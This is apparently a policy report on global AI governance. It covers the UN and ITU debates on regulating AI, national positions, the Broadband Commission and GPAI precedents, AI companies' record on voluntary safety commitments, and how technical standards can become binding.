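The United States has opposed giving the UN authority over AI, and a treaty without the United States would not cover most of the leading AI developers. China, the European Union and many developing countries are friendlier to the UN, but they have mainly asked it for cooperation on standards, scientific evidence, equipment and training. When the ITU's members met in November 2026, the sharpest reported disagreement over AI was about whether the agency should even support work on regulation.

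### What officials expected in July 2026

ITU deputy head Tomas Lamanauskas considered binding global frameworks essentially unachievable for now, according to Stokel-Walker. He expected the gap to be filled by "national frameworks applied globally" and by company policies that reach users wherever they live. The EU's AI Act is an example of the first. An example of the second is a developer in California deciding what its chatbot may say about elections and applying the same policy in Nairobi.

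General Assembly president Annalena Baerbock called agreement among 193 member states "almost impossible" when asked how the UN could give poorer countries real power over AI's rules instead of "a performative seat at the table". Anja Kaspersen of the IEEE, an engineering association that writes technical standards, thought a treaty would be "difficult" to get before the second Global Dialogue in May 2027.

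Governments can act through the UN without unanimity, so Baerbock's answer explains less than it seems to. AP reported that the General Assembly approved the Scientific Panel by an overwhelming vote despite strong objections from the United States. States can also make a treaty that includes only those that choose to join. The harder problem is that the few countries with most of the advanced AI companies can stay out.

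### Where governments stand

#### The United States

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The US government has since objected to the Scientific Panel. It also opposed AI rules at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Common Dreams reported, while India's technology minister was hoping for more than 80 signatures on the summit's declaration. In June, it persuaded 34 other countries to sign a joint statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI.

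President Trump took a similar approach at home in Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, which makes pre-release access to AI models voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement. Tanner and colleagues explain that officials use a classified process to decide which systems are "covered frontier models".

The order does not mention testing or specify what officials should do with up to 30 days of access beyond identifying a covered model. A separate government centre has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, but it's unclear whether the two schemes will connect.

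A government that will not license AI models itself is unlikely to let a UN body do so. In theory, a government unwilling to restrict only its own companies could accept a treaty that also restricted Chinese ones. But Kratsios objected to international control as such, so a reciprocal treaty would address his objection only if governments enforced it themselves.

This resistance predates Trump. Devex reported that the Biden administration had also dampened the UN's ambitions. The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI wanted $10 billion in start-up money for its proposed global fund, but even its members thought it premature to pursue the international AI agency that Guterres had floated in 2023. Biden's diplomats led the General Assembly's first AI resolution in March 2024, so they were willing to use the UN for recommendations. A future president might return to that position, but it would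 still fall far short of accepting a UN regulator.

#### China

Chinese officials speak warmly of international cooperation. Stokel-Walker reported that the industry minister, Li Lecheng, called for "openness and inclusiveness" and a jointly built "global industrial ecosystem" at the summit in Geneva. Later in July, China's main economic planning agency published an action plan for AI cooperation covering eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security governance.

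None of this would let an international body give orders to governments, and neither would WAICO as China has described it. In earlier disputes over the internet, China and Russia wanted governments to have more control and companies and civil society to have less, according to *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* by Alexander (2026), a former US official who worked on the other side. But a government can want states to run AI governance and still object to an outside inspector in its own data centres.

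#### The European Union

The EU accepts binding rules on AI more readily than the United States does, since it has written its own and ratified the Council of Europe's treaty. At the Global Dialogue, Roberto Viola warned of a race to the bottom, in which countries weaken their rules to attract business. His warning is an argument for common rules, but he also wanted independent science, which the Scientific Panel can provide without any power over companies.

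The EU needs a UN regulator less than a country with no AI law does, because the EU can already fine developers that sell in Europe. A global treaty would help it mainly by putting the same costs on companies elsewhere, and only if the treaty were about as strict as EU law.

#### Developing countries

Developing countries do not have a single position, but many want computing power, skills and investment. Governments as a group ranked capacity-building first in their submissions to the Global Dialogue. Kerry (2024), in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint*, had already observed that the benefits of AI mattered more to many UN members than safety and ethics. Guterres responded to this demand at the Dialogue by announcing a Global Fund for AI and a capacity-building network.

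The UN also attracts these governments because each state has one vote in the General Assembly, whereas the G7 at most invites them as guests. Some participants in the policy discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised saw the Dialogue as the first real opportunity for governments in the global South to shape AI governance. Such a seat is worth having even if the forum cannot make rules, but it gives these governments no way to make a foreign developer comply, which was the point of the question to Baerbock.

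### The ITU's 2026 conference

The ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference (PP-26) met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. It was the first chance since the commission's launch for all ITU members to decide what the agency should do about AI. The relevant text was Resolution 214, which governments had adopted in Bucharest four years earlier.

That resolution, ITU's *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), was modest. Governments told the agency to work on AI "within its mandate and core competencies", by continuing studies and training on AI related to telecommunications and by promoting the networks that AI needs. They also told the secretary-general to keep working with other UN agencies through the AI for Good platform and to report to the Council every year. The resolution does not mention licensing AI models or testing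 them for safety.

The first draft came partly from Canada and the United States' *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022), and European governments submitted a separate text. By 2026 the US government wanted to narrow the work it had helped to start.

#### The proposed changes

Six proposals to amend Resolution 214 reached the conference. They came from the United States, Australia, the African Telecommunication Union, the Arab states, a European group of telecommunications authorities, and China, India and Vietnam jointly. A week before the conference opened, telecommunications consultant Anthony Rutkowski described all but the American proposal as modest in an article for CircleID.

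The US text would have barred ITU work supporting AI governance, regulation or ethics, and removed references to shared concerns. It would also have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". That phrase usually means AI far more capable than people, while most of the resolution concerns ordinary uses of AI in communications networks.

Kim, who held senior posts at the ITU until 2025, wrote in *전쟁과 AI 시대의 국제전기통신연합* (2026) that the US representative opposed a larger role for the agency in regulating or controlling AI. This is an opinion article, but it agrees with Rutkowski's description of the proposal.

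In *Proposals for the work of the Conference*, dated 9 March 2026, the US government proposed "No Change" to the entire ITU Constitution and Convention. It argued that the existing texts were clear and flexible enough, and that governments could change policy more efficiently by other means. The document was not specifically about AI. But governments would have to amend the Constitution before the ITU could regulate AI models, so the proposal, if accepted, would have ruled out such regulation until the next conference.

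#### The older dispute over the internet

The argument about AI resembles a much older one about whether the ITU should govern the internet. According to the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026), a central question for the conference was whether governments would use ITU resolutions to expand the agency's authority over the internet. Some governments wanted to renegotiate the International Telecommunication Regulations, one of the ITU's two sets of treaty rules, while others wanted to end the review of them. The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports an open internet, opposed new negotiations because the last ones, in 2012, had split governments over the internet.

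In *Call for AI Red Lines*, Hill (2025), one participant in the review, urged the ITU's expert group on the regulations to support binding treaty provisions on the use of AI in international telecommunications services. That subject fits the ITU's existing treaty powers much better than chatbots do. Such a provision might, for example, place a new duty on operators that use AI to route international calls. But supporters first had to persuade governments to reopen a treaty that had divided them for 14 years.

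#### Australia's proposal

Australia was concerned about how the ITU runs its existing AI work. Kim reports that Australia proposed more transparency for AI for Good, sustainable funding and stronger oversight by the Council. According to a 2026 ITU Council document, the Council had already put 1 million Swiss francs of the previous year's savings towards 18 consultants and short-term project staff for AI for Good in 2026 and 2027. That was about 9 per cent of the savings.

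The commission relies on the ITU for its staff, so stronger oversight by the ITU Council could affect it. The United States and China both won seats on the Council in November. If the Council began to review the commission's budget and results, both governments would gain some influence over the commission, on which neither has a seat. They could use that influence to demand clearer results or to keep the commission away from regulation.

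Kim wanted closer scrutiny because of the ITU's poor record of acting on criticism. By January 2026 it had carried out only 40.3 per cent of the recommendations it had accepted from the UN's Joint Inspection Unit between 2017 and 2024, the lowest rate of 28 organisations. The average was 81.2 per cent. These figures measure administration, not technical skill, but a government deciding whether to give the ITU power over companies would have reason to ask about them.

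#### What governments adopted

Of the 179 member states that attended, 158 signed the Final Acts, the conference's formal record of its decisions, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. The agreed priorities include technical expertise in developing countries and AI standards for security and interoperability (making different systems work together). Gibson also reports that governments reached consensus on priorities for AI, networks and space communications.

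Neither the US ban nor Australia's oversight plan appears among the priorities the ITU announced. The ITU posted a provisional version of the Final Acts on 27 November but restricted it to authorised users, so the public could not check the new wording of Resolution 214. The announced priorities are compatible with a compromise in which the agency keeps its technical and training work on AI but gains no regulatory power.

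### The case for voluntary bodies

Kerry, one of Tanner's co-authors, argued for voluntary cooperation in August 2024, before the UN had created its panel or Dialogue. He wrote that involving "a body of 193 nations" in most of this work was "a poor prescription for agility and flexibility". Smaller groups of like-minded countries had moved faster. The G7's code of conduct for AI developers, for instance, had won the support of 53 countries within about a year of the start of the Hiroshima Process.

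Kerry's second reason was uncertainty. Climate scientists can draw on a vast record of weather observations, but only a small group of experts holds most of the knowledge about advanced AI. Kerry concluded that the field was "far from ripe for centralized governance". A treaty, which takes years to amend, might lock in today's mistakes. A voluntary code is easier to revise, as the G7 has shown with its reporting framework.

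Kerry also denied that poorer countries were as excluded as the Advisory Body's figures suggested, saying that Rwanda, Nigeria, Kenya and others had taken part in efforts the figures left out. However, the G7 had written its code without these countries.

His argument about speed has held up less well, because governments can abandon flexible arrangements as quickly as they agree to them. The concrete results he listed from work in smaller groups included the EU's legislation, a bill in Canada and an executive order by President Biden. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Canada's bill lapsed the same month. The EU's law is still in force, although legislators have postponed part of it.

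Supporters of voluntary bodies also argue that such bodies keep the major powers involved. The Global Dialogue gives this some support, since the United States sent an official to speak there a few months after objecting to the panel. But neither the US nor the Chinese government is a member of the commission, which cannot impose anything on anyone, so a lack of binding power is clearly not enough to attract them, though it may be necessary.

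### The case for binding rules

The race to the bottom that Viola describes is one reason for a treaty. A government that requires six months of testing may fear that developers will move to a country that requires none. If a treaty obliges both countries to require the tests, neither can attract developers by dropping them.

Free riding is a related problem, in which a country benefits from other countries' safety work without paying for any. For example, three countries might each be able to run a testing programme. Each programme would cost the country running it 6 units and, by making AI safer everywhere, would be worth 4 units to each of the three.

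| Countries running a programme | Result for each country that does | Result for each country that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 − 6 = 6 | None in this position |
| 2 | 8 − 6 = 2 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 − 6 = −2 | 4 |
| 0 | None in this position | 0 |

A country is 2 units better off without a programme, whatever the others do. If all three reason this way, each ends up with nothing instead of 6 units. A treaty solves the problem if a country that breaks it loses more than 2 units, perhaps through reduced trade.

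In the same example, the treaty cannot penalize a country that never joins, and that country can still gain 8 units while the other two do the testing. Not all governments face these incentives. If testing were worth 7 units to a country at home, it would test whatever the others did, which may be closer to the EU's reasons for acting alone.

If Lamanauskas is right about what will replace global rules, a person's safeguards will depend on where they live and which company's product they use. A user in Paris can rely on a regulator with power over the developer, while a user in Lomé may have only the company's own policy, which the company can change.

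In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) argue that the next UN secretary-general should build on the UN's human rights work. They point to a 2021 report by the UN human rights office, which recommended that governments "expressly ban" AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law. The report also recommended moratoriums on the sale and use of AI systems that carry a high risk to human rights. On this view, serious abuses should be illegal everywhere, however much a government wants the investment.

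Opponents of a global treaty can reply that it might do very little for the user in Lomé. Governments with different ideas of privacy or free speech could agree only on vague wording, and Togo would still need a regulator able to apply it. This objection is strong against a treaty covering every use of AI but weaker against a ban on a few specific practices.

Autonomous weapons are a test of that narrower approach. Guterres said in 2019 that machines able to kill without human involvement "should be prohibited by international law". An expert group of governments was due to hold its final session on the subject in September 2026, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026). Two months later, Hickok and colleagues still described a binding agreement as under discussion. Seven years of support from the head of the UN had not produced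 one, although governments may be more reluctant to give up control over weapons than over chatbots.

Agreement among all 193 UN member states may also be the wrong goal for governing the most powerful models. The largest AI supercomputers are concentrated in the United States and China, so a treaty between those two countries could cover most of that computing power. But other countries would have no vote, and the rivalry between the two makes such a treaty hard to negotiate.

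### What governments asked for after July

Calls for stronger control of advanced AI continued through the autumn, when Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, issued a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The title is stronger than the commission's language of trust and access. But governments can exercise control through a treaty, national laws or agreements with developers, and the title does not specify which.

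Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said that a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November had heeded the call. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed* calls it a UN special summit. The Finnish transport and communications ministry said the summit's main message was that AI development should be human-centric and well governed, and that more attention should go to sharing the benefits evenly. That message creates no legal duty and gives the commission no task. It is also mild for a meeting on AI safety, and the commissioners could have endorsed it without changing anything they do.

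A week later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the plan for Britain to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

Independent checks and incident reporting could become precise legal duties, but Burnham seems to want political agreement first. Business Quarter (2026), in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, reported that he had indicated international principles should come before a British AI law. The G20 cannot legislate, so even a strong compact would bind companies only after governments put it into national law or a treaty.

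Britain's choice of the G20 as the forum leaves the commission without an obvious part in the negotiations. The United States, China and the EU all belong to the G20, but none of the eight governments on the commission has its own seat there. The African Union belongs to both the G20 and the commission, and Estonia has an indirect voice in the G20 through the EU.

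## Can a commission without legal power change what governments and companies do?

A commission without legal power can change policy, but similar bodies have found it easier to get attention and promises than to get those promises kept. The Broadband Commission, the model for the AI for Good commission, spent 15 years campaigning for internet access. Access grew a lot in that time, though it is hard to say how much of the growth the campaign caused. AI companies have made several voluntary safety promises since 2023, and researchers have found that the companies kept some, ignored others and later weakened many.

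### Influence without legal power

The commission could persuade governments to take up a problem or think about it differently. It could publish targets and compare how well countries or companies meet them. It could broker money and pledges by introducing people who need funding to people who have it. It could also make refusal embarrassing, for example by asking Microsoft for something in front of ministers and rival companies.

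People can easily mistake a commission's activity for influence, so the table lists the evidence that would show each method working, next to the weaker evidence a commission might offer instead.

| Method | Good evidence that it worked | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Setting an agenda | Governments put the commission's idea into laws or budgets that they had not already planned | Speeches praising the commission |
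| Publishing targets and comparisons | Low scorers improve faster than similar countries or companies that nobody scored | The world average improves |
| Brokering money and pledges | Money reaches projects that had no funding before | A large total of pledges |
| Making refusal embarrassing | A company that had refused changes its mind after a public request | A company agrees to do what it already does |

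The best-known successes of global commissions came from setting an agenda. In 1987 a UN commission under Gro Harlem Brundtland, then Norway's prime minister, popularised the idea of sustainable development, and governments built the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio around it. In 2001 a Canadian-sponsored commission argued that states have a "responsibility to protect" people from mass atrocities, and UN members endorsed a version of this in 2005. Both commissions gave governments a new idea to use in their own texts. But these are famous cases, and people forget the commissions whose reports had little effect. The AI for Good commission still needs a new idea of its own, because its three themes of trust, access and impact were familiar at the UN before it started.

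Comparisons of companies can work by giving campaigners material to use. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Kogen's study of an index that scores technology and telecommunications companies on their respect for users' rights. Kogen read internal documents, interviewed people from companies and civil society groups, and found that the index helped social movements because its results were clear and newsworthy. A similar index would be awkward for the commission, which would have to score its own members, including the company that Benioff runs.

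### The Broadband Commission

The ITU, UNESCO, Paul Kagame and the Mexican businessman Carlos Slim set up the Broadband Commission in 2010. One of its central roles was to use its high-profile members to argue for broadband, according to its *15 years of broadband advocacy*. More than 170 people served on it, and its 36 working groups covered subjects such as small businesses and data in education (Broadband Commission archive). Its annual report, *The State of Broadband*, made more than 70 policy recommendations over 15 editions.

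The Broadband Commission appears to have concluded in 2025, as Munga wrote. Its website now gives its dates as 2010 to 2025, explains that its targets expired at the end of that year, and thanks the commissioners and staff. A newspaper reported that Kagame had co-chaired it "for the past 16 years", which would take it into 2026, but that count is probably imprecise.

#### Targets and results

The Broadband Commission published targets that anyone could check, and the AI for Good commission's launch documents contain nothing comparable. In 2018 the Broadband Commission adopted seven targets for 2025, including ones on national broadband plans, prices and digital skills. One target, headed "get everyone online", was for 75 per cent of the world's people to be using the internet, up from about half at the time.

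Munga found that it had missed several of its more ambitious targets, including getting 75 per cent of the world's people online. It missed that one narrowly, since the 2.2 billion people still offline are a little over a quarter of the world. The world was never close to getting everyone online, and in Africa only 36 per cent of people use the internet.

Most people who are offline live within reach of broadband. In July 2025, ITU quoted Tawfik Jelassi, a senior UNESCO official, as saying that 95 per cent of humanity was within reach of it. If 5 per cent are out of reach and more than a quarter are offline, roughly four in five offline people are within reach of broadband but don't use it. Jelassi pointed to cost, skills and a shortage of content in local languages. A commission that only urged governments to build more networks would therefore do little for most offline people.

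#### How much did it cause?

At the AI commission's launch event, Kagame said that the Broadband Commission "actually delivered results", citing increased connectivity on every continent (allAfrica, *Success of New Commission On AI Depends On Public, Private Cooperation*, 2026).

Internet use was already rising before the Broadband Commission was set up in 2010. The number of users had roughly doubled in the previous five years, from one billion to two billion. It kept rising afterwards as smartphones became cheaper, incomes grew, and mobile operators built networks because they expected to profit from them. Many more people would probably have come online even if the Commission had never met.

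A better test would compare countries. Suppose one government adopts a broadband plan that the Broadband Commission recommended, and internet use rises from 30 to 50 per cent, while in a similar country without a plan it rises from 30 to 45 per cent. The plan might explain 5 of the 20 percentage points. The Commission could take credit for those 5 points only if the first government would not have adopted a plan anyway. That is hard to know, because governments that already care about broadband are the most likely to follow its advice.

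Neither the Broadband Commission's reports nor the ITU's supervision amounted to such a test. The Broadband Commission tracked its own progress towards the targets, most recently in a June 2025 report summarised by eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on online trade. Two months later, the ITU's secretary-general sent an ITU Council working group *Updates on the activities of the Broadband Commission for Sustainable Development* (2025) and invited the group "to note this document".

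Munga's assessment is more independent, but she compared results with targets and did not estimate the Broadband Commission's contribution. Missing a target doesn't prove that the commission had no effect, since internet use might have been even lower without it. The evidence supports little more than her conclusion that advocacy does not always lead to the target being met.

#### Giga and Partner2Connect

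The Broadband Commission may have done more through the projects that grew out of it. Munga credits it with seeding Giga, which UNICEF and the ITU launched in 2019 to connect every school to the internet by 2030. In its closing notice, the Broadband Commission claims slightly less, listing Giga among several initiatives that its work continues to inform.

Giga's work is easier to judge than a recommendation, because anyone can count the schools that go online. But the count could overstate the Broadband Commission's influence, because a mobile operator might have connected some of the schools anyway, and UNICEF and the ITU might have started the project without the commission's encouragement.

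The Partner2Connect coalition's $100 billion in pledges poses the same problem. A mobile operator can pledge to spend $1 billion on new masts that its board approved last year. The pledge raises the total but connects nobody who would not have been connected anyway. To show that the coalition made a difference, the ITU would need to separate new spending from spending that companies had already planned, and check that the pledged money was spent.

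### The Global Partnership on AI

Carey's main cautionary example for the commission was the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which Canada and France took the lead in creating. It began in 2020 with 15 members, including the United States, and grew to 29 within four years. Carey relied on *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), an assessment from Brookings, an American research institute.

GPAI's members disagreed about what it was for. Experts joined believing they would recommend policy. The United States and some large European countries insisted that governments would make policy elsewhere, in places like the OECD, and that GPAI should produce practical tools for carrying it out. Brookings traces the experts' frustration and a "dearth of useful outputs" to this confusion.

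Canada and France oversaw most of GPAI's work through research centres in Montreal and Paris, which left other members with little sense of ownership. This arrangement also complicated funding, because governments find it nearly impossible to give money to another government's centre. To attract members, GPAI had let them expect that contributions would be small or voluntary. Its uncertain budget led to high staff turnover. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

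Carey's verdict that GPAI "largely failed" is harsher than his source's. Brookings treats the merger with the OECD's AI work, announced in July 2024, as a correction that would strengthen GPAI, and praises membership growth as its clearest success. But recruiting members is a modest achievement for a body founded to guide AI policy, and Brookings gives no example of a government that acted differently because of GPAI.

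The members chose this outcome themselves. A working group that began with 18 of them met five times in early 2024 and came up with two options: keep the existing structure with a secretariat elsewhere, or form a joint partnership with the OECD (OECD, 2024). The joint partnership brought together 44 countries. It kept the GPAI name and has a community of more than 500 experts (OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*).

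The AI for Good commission starts with an advantage over GPAI because an established UN agency provides its staff. But like GPAI's, its purpose is unclear. Benioff called it a conversation, while Kagame wanted practical outcomes, and a similar disagreement frustrated GPAI's experts. The commission's member companies could easily pay for its work, though Brookings warns that money from large technology companies comes with conditions.

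### Have AI companies kept their promises?

AI companies have made voluntary promises before, and researchers have now had time to check some of them.

#### The White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report on their limitations.

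Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately. They agreed on about three-quarters of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest. Scores averaged 53 per cent and ranged from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it.

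Seven of these companies now have seats on the commission. Anthropic scored 80 per cent, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon 67, NVIDIA and Salesforce 50 each, and Cohere 43. They averaged about 63 per cent, somewhat better than the group as a whole.

The scores could be too low, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. The scores could also be too high, because companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would want to do anyway to sell the models.

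The scores also cannot show that the promises changed anything, since Wang and colleagues did not measure what the companies were doing beforehand. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that publishes guidance on safety, averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other ten companies. Belonging to a small group may help companies keep their promises, which would be encouraging for the commission. But the companies most serious about safety, or with the most staff to work on it, may have been the ones that joined.

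#### The Seoul commitments

Carey wanted the commission to produce commitments with names and deadlines. The commitments made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 had both. Sixteen companies agreed to publish a *safety framework*, a document explaining how they would assess and respond to severe risks, before the next summit in February 2025. Four more companies signed later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation group METR, reports that 12 companies have published one.

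*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, still had no framework in November 2025. Zhipu (now Z.ai), one of the three, still had none in June 2026. Naming the companies and setting deadlines made it easy to see which ones had broken the promise, but did not make them keep it.

Publishing a framework was also easier than writing a strong one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, which makes it nearly impossible to tell later whether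 they have kept their word.

A company that copied all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. Most could therefore have done much better without inventing anything, though it may be unfair to hold a young industry to the standards of nuclear power. The scores cover only what companies wrote down, so their actual practice could be better or worse.

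#### Promises that change

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tracked 710 commitments through 12 revisions and found that three-quarters of the changes to them weakened or removed a commitment. Companies did not clearly disclose 64 per cent of all significant changes in their own accounts of the revisions. If vague mentions count as disclosure, the figure falls to 30 per cent. Companies were more likely to leave out a weakening than a strengthening.

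These figures warrant some caution. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened even if it had also become stronger in another respect, which raises the share of weakenings. An AI model did the first round of coding, and no second person coded the changes independently.

A panel of seven experts who assessed nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that the largest developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models came close to a dangerous threshold. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did, which is an example of the free-rider problem. Anthropic still got the best grade, a C+. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so it is not a neutral judge, but the companies' revised documents are public. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*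 (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

Voluntary promises can still prepare the way for law. Companies started publishing safety frameworks in 2023, and California now requires large developers to have one. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers are also expected to have a framework. Legislators could point to documents that companies had already written, which made it harder to argue that the requirement was impractical. This is the most hopeful precedent for the commission, although the promise became binding only when a legislature acted.

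#### Newer promises

The leading developers have continued to sign voluntary texts without the commission's help. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI joined a White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls in September 2026. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft were among those that signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten voluntary principles that followed a meeting with King Charles III, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

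OpenAI signed both texts, and Meta and xAI signed the American one, though none of the three is a founding member of the commission. The companies had obvious reasons to accept these invitations, since the US president can help or hurt an American AI company and a king attracts publicity. No government on the commission has comparable power over these developers, and they have better-known places to make promises about safety.

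### What the commission has produced

The commission first met on 8 July 2026. ITU reported that the meeting ended with a general appeal for urgent action, and IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, repeated the appeal in almost the same words. Bogdan-Martin mentioned the commission in her speech that day but did not announce any work by it.

The table covers what the commission and its hosts had made public by 11 August, about five weeks after the meeting.

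| Output | Who should act? | What should they do? | By when? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal from the first meeting | Not stated | Act urgently on trust, access and practical uses of AI | Not stated |
| Kagame's remarks at the launch event | Governments and businesses in general | Work together to spread the benefits of AI | Not stated |
| Plan to add commissioners | The commission | Appoint people with wider expertise | Not stated |
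| Focus Group on Agentic AI (announced by AI for Good, not the commission) | Experts who join the group | Develop ways to identify AI agents and hold them accountable | Not stated |
| Reports, pledges, working groups or funding from the commission | None listed on its website | None listed | None listed |

None of these would pass Carey's test. The focus group is the most specific, but it belongs to the ITU's wider AI for Good programme, so the commission should not get credit for it just because the announcement came in the same week.

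The AI for Good Global Commission's appeal is a poor start, because nobody could ever show that a government or company had ignored it. Five weeks is a short time, though, and the commission invited readers of its website to sign up for news of "reports, events and key developments", which suggests it intended to publish more.

Wang and colleagues recommend that voluntary commitments define success, suit the companies that make them, and let the public check the results, perhaps through a report after six months. The commission could most easily apply these recommendations to internet access. It could ask MTN, Orange and Vodafone to publish, for each African country where they operate, how many people live within reach of their networks but don't buy data, and what the cheapest plan costs as a share of an average income. Each company could then set a price target and report on it at the 2027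 summit. The operators already hold most of this information, so they would struggle to justify a refusal to the African ministers who sit with them.

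## Can technical standards turn voluntary guidance into obligations?

A technical standard can become an obligation if a legislature puts it into law or a buyer puts it into a contract, but the body that writes it usually can't make it binding. Trade law also obliges governments to take international standards into account when they regulate products. The commission has no formal part in writing the ITU's AI standards, even though the ITU runs its secretariat.

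### How the ITU makes a standard

The ITU's technical standards, called Recommendations, come from study groups, which are standing committees of experts from governments, companies and universities. Study Group 17 covers security. Study Group 21 covers multimedia, including the evaluation of AI models. Most Recommendations go through five stages, the last three of which ITU's *Standards approval* describes:

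1. **Proposal.** A member suggests a topic, and the study group decides whether to take it up. In June 2026 Study Group 17 accepted 71 of 78 proposals, according to ITU (2026).
2. **Drafting.** Editors write the text, using written contributions from members.
3. **Consent.** The study group, or a working party within it, agrees that the draft is ready for final review.
4. **Last Call.** The ITU posts the draft for four weeks so that governments and member companies can comment. If they send nothing beyond editorial corrections, the draft becomes a Recommendation.
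5. **Further review.** If someone raises a substantive point, experts usually revise the draft and members get another three weeks to look at it. A draft that still attracts comments goes to the next study group meeting.

At that meeting the study group can approve the draft or fail to agree on it. ITU's *About AAP* also lists restarting the Last Call as an option.

The ITU introduced this fast-track procedure in 2001. Approval now takes two months on average, compared with about four years until the mid-1990s, but the two months start only once a draft is ready.

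Drafts with policy or regulatory implications must go through the slower traditional approval process. The ITU consults governments before the final decision, and one government can block the text by opposing it at the approval meeting. In June 2026 Study Group 17 sent two AI texts down this route. One sets security requirements for AI systems and the other for federated machine learning, which trains a model on data held in separate places. At the same meeting the group failed to approve guidelines on digital watermarking. Recommendations approved through the slower process have the same status as any others and are no more binding.

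The commission is not a member of the ITU and cannot submit a draft, comment in a Last Call or block approval. Its members can do some of this through their own organisations. For example, Rwanda's government could propose a standard on testing medical chatbots, but it would do so as an ITU member state, and the study group could reject it.

### Laws, purchases and contracts

An ITU Recommendation can acquire legal force when a government agency chooses to write it into its rules, as the US Access Board did with Recommendation G.722.2 in its accessibility rules. Since January 2018, equipment that federal agencies buy for two-way voice calls over internet networks has had to encode speech as the Recommendation describes or follow an alternative from another standards body.

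The same example shows the method's limits. The rules cover what the government buys and uses, so a company that sells only to private customers can ignore them. An agency can accept noncompliant equipment if compliance would be an undue burden or if nothing on the market complies fully. The rules also refer to a particular edition of the Recommendation, so the ITU cannot change American law by revising it.

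A law can instead leave a standard voluntary and reward companies for following it. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A company that uses another method has to show that it meets those requirements. The European committee responsible for these standards had its first one approved by July 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. Following an ITU Recommendation does not by itself create this presumption, because the EU reserves it for standards that recognised European bodies adopt at the European Commission's request.

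Private contracts can make a technical standard binding without legislation. A hospital can require a supplier to test a chatbot against a named standard, and sue for breach if the supplier doesn't. This works well for customers with bargaining power, but a small clinic in Lomé that accepts a developer's standard terms online cannot add such a clause.

Insurers and lenders can also press companies to follow standards. In the 1890s American fire insurers began paying for tests of electrical products at what became Underwriters Laboratories, because faulty wiring was costing them money. Philippe Metzger of the International Electrotechnical Commission told Stokel-Walker that following international standards makes a company "more bankable". An insurer could charge more to cover an untested AI model, but it would first need enough claims to know which tests predict losses. A very large developer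 could also do without the insurance.

### The WTO agreement

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which has bound members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) since 1995, limits governments' ability to keep out foreign goods through product rules. Under article 2.4, a government that regulates a product must use relevant international standards as a basis for its rules, if these exist or are nearly complete. It can depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as protecting health or national security.

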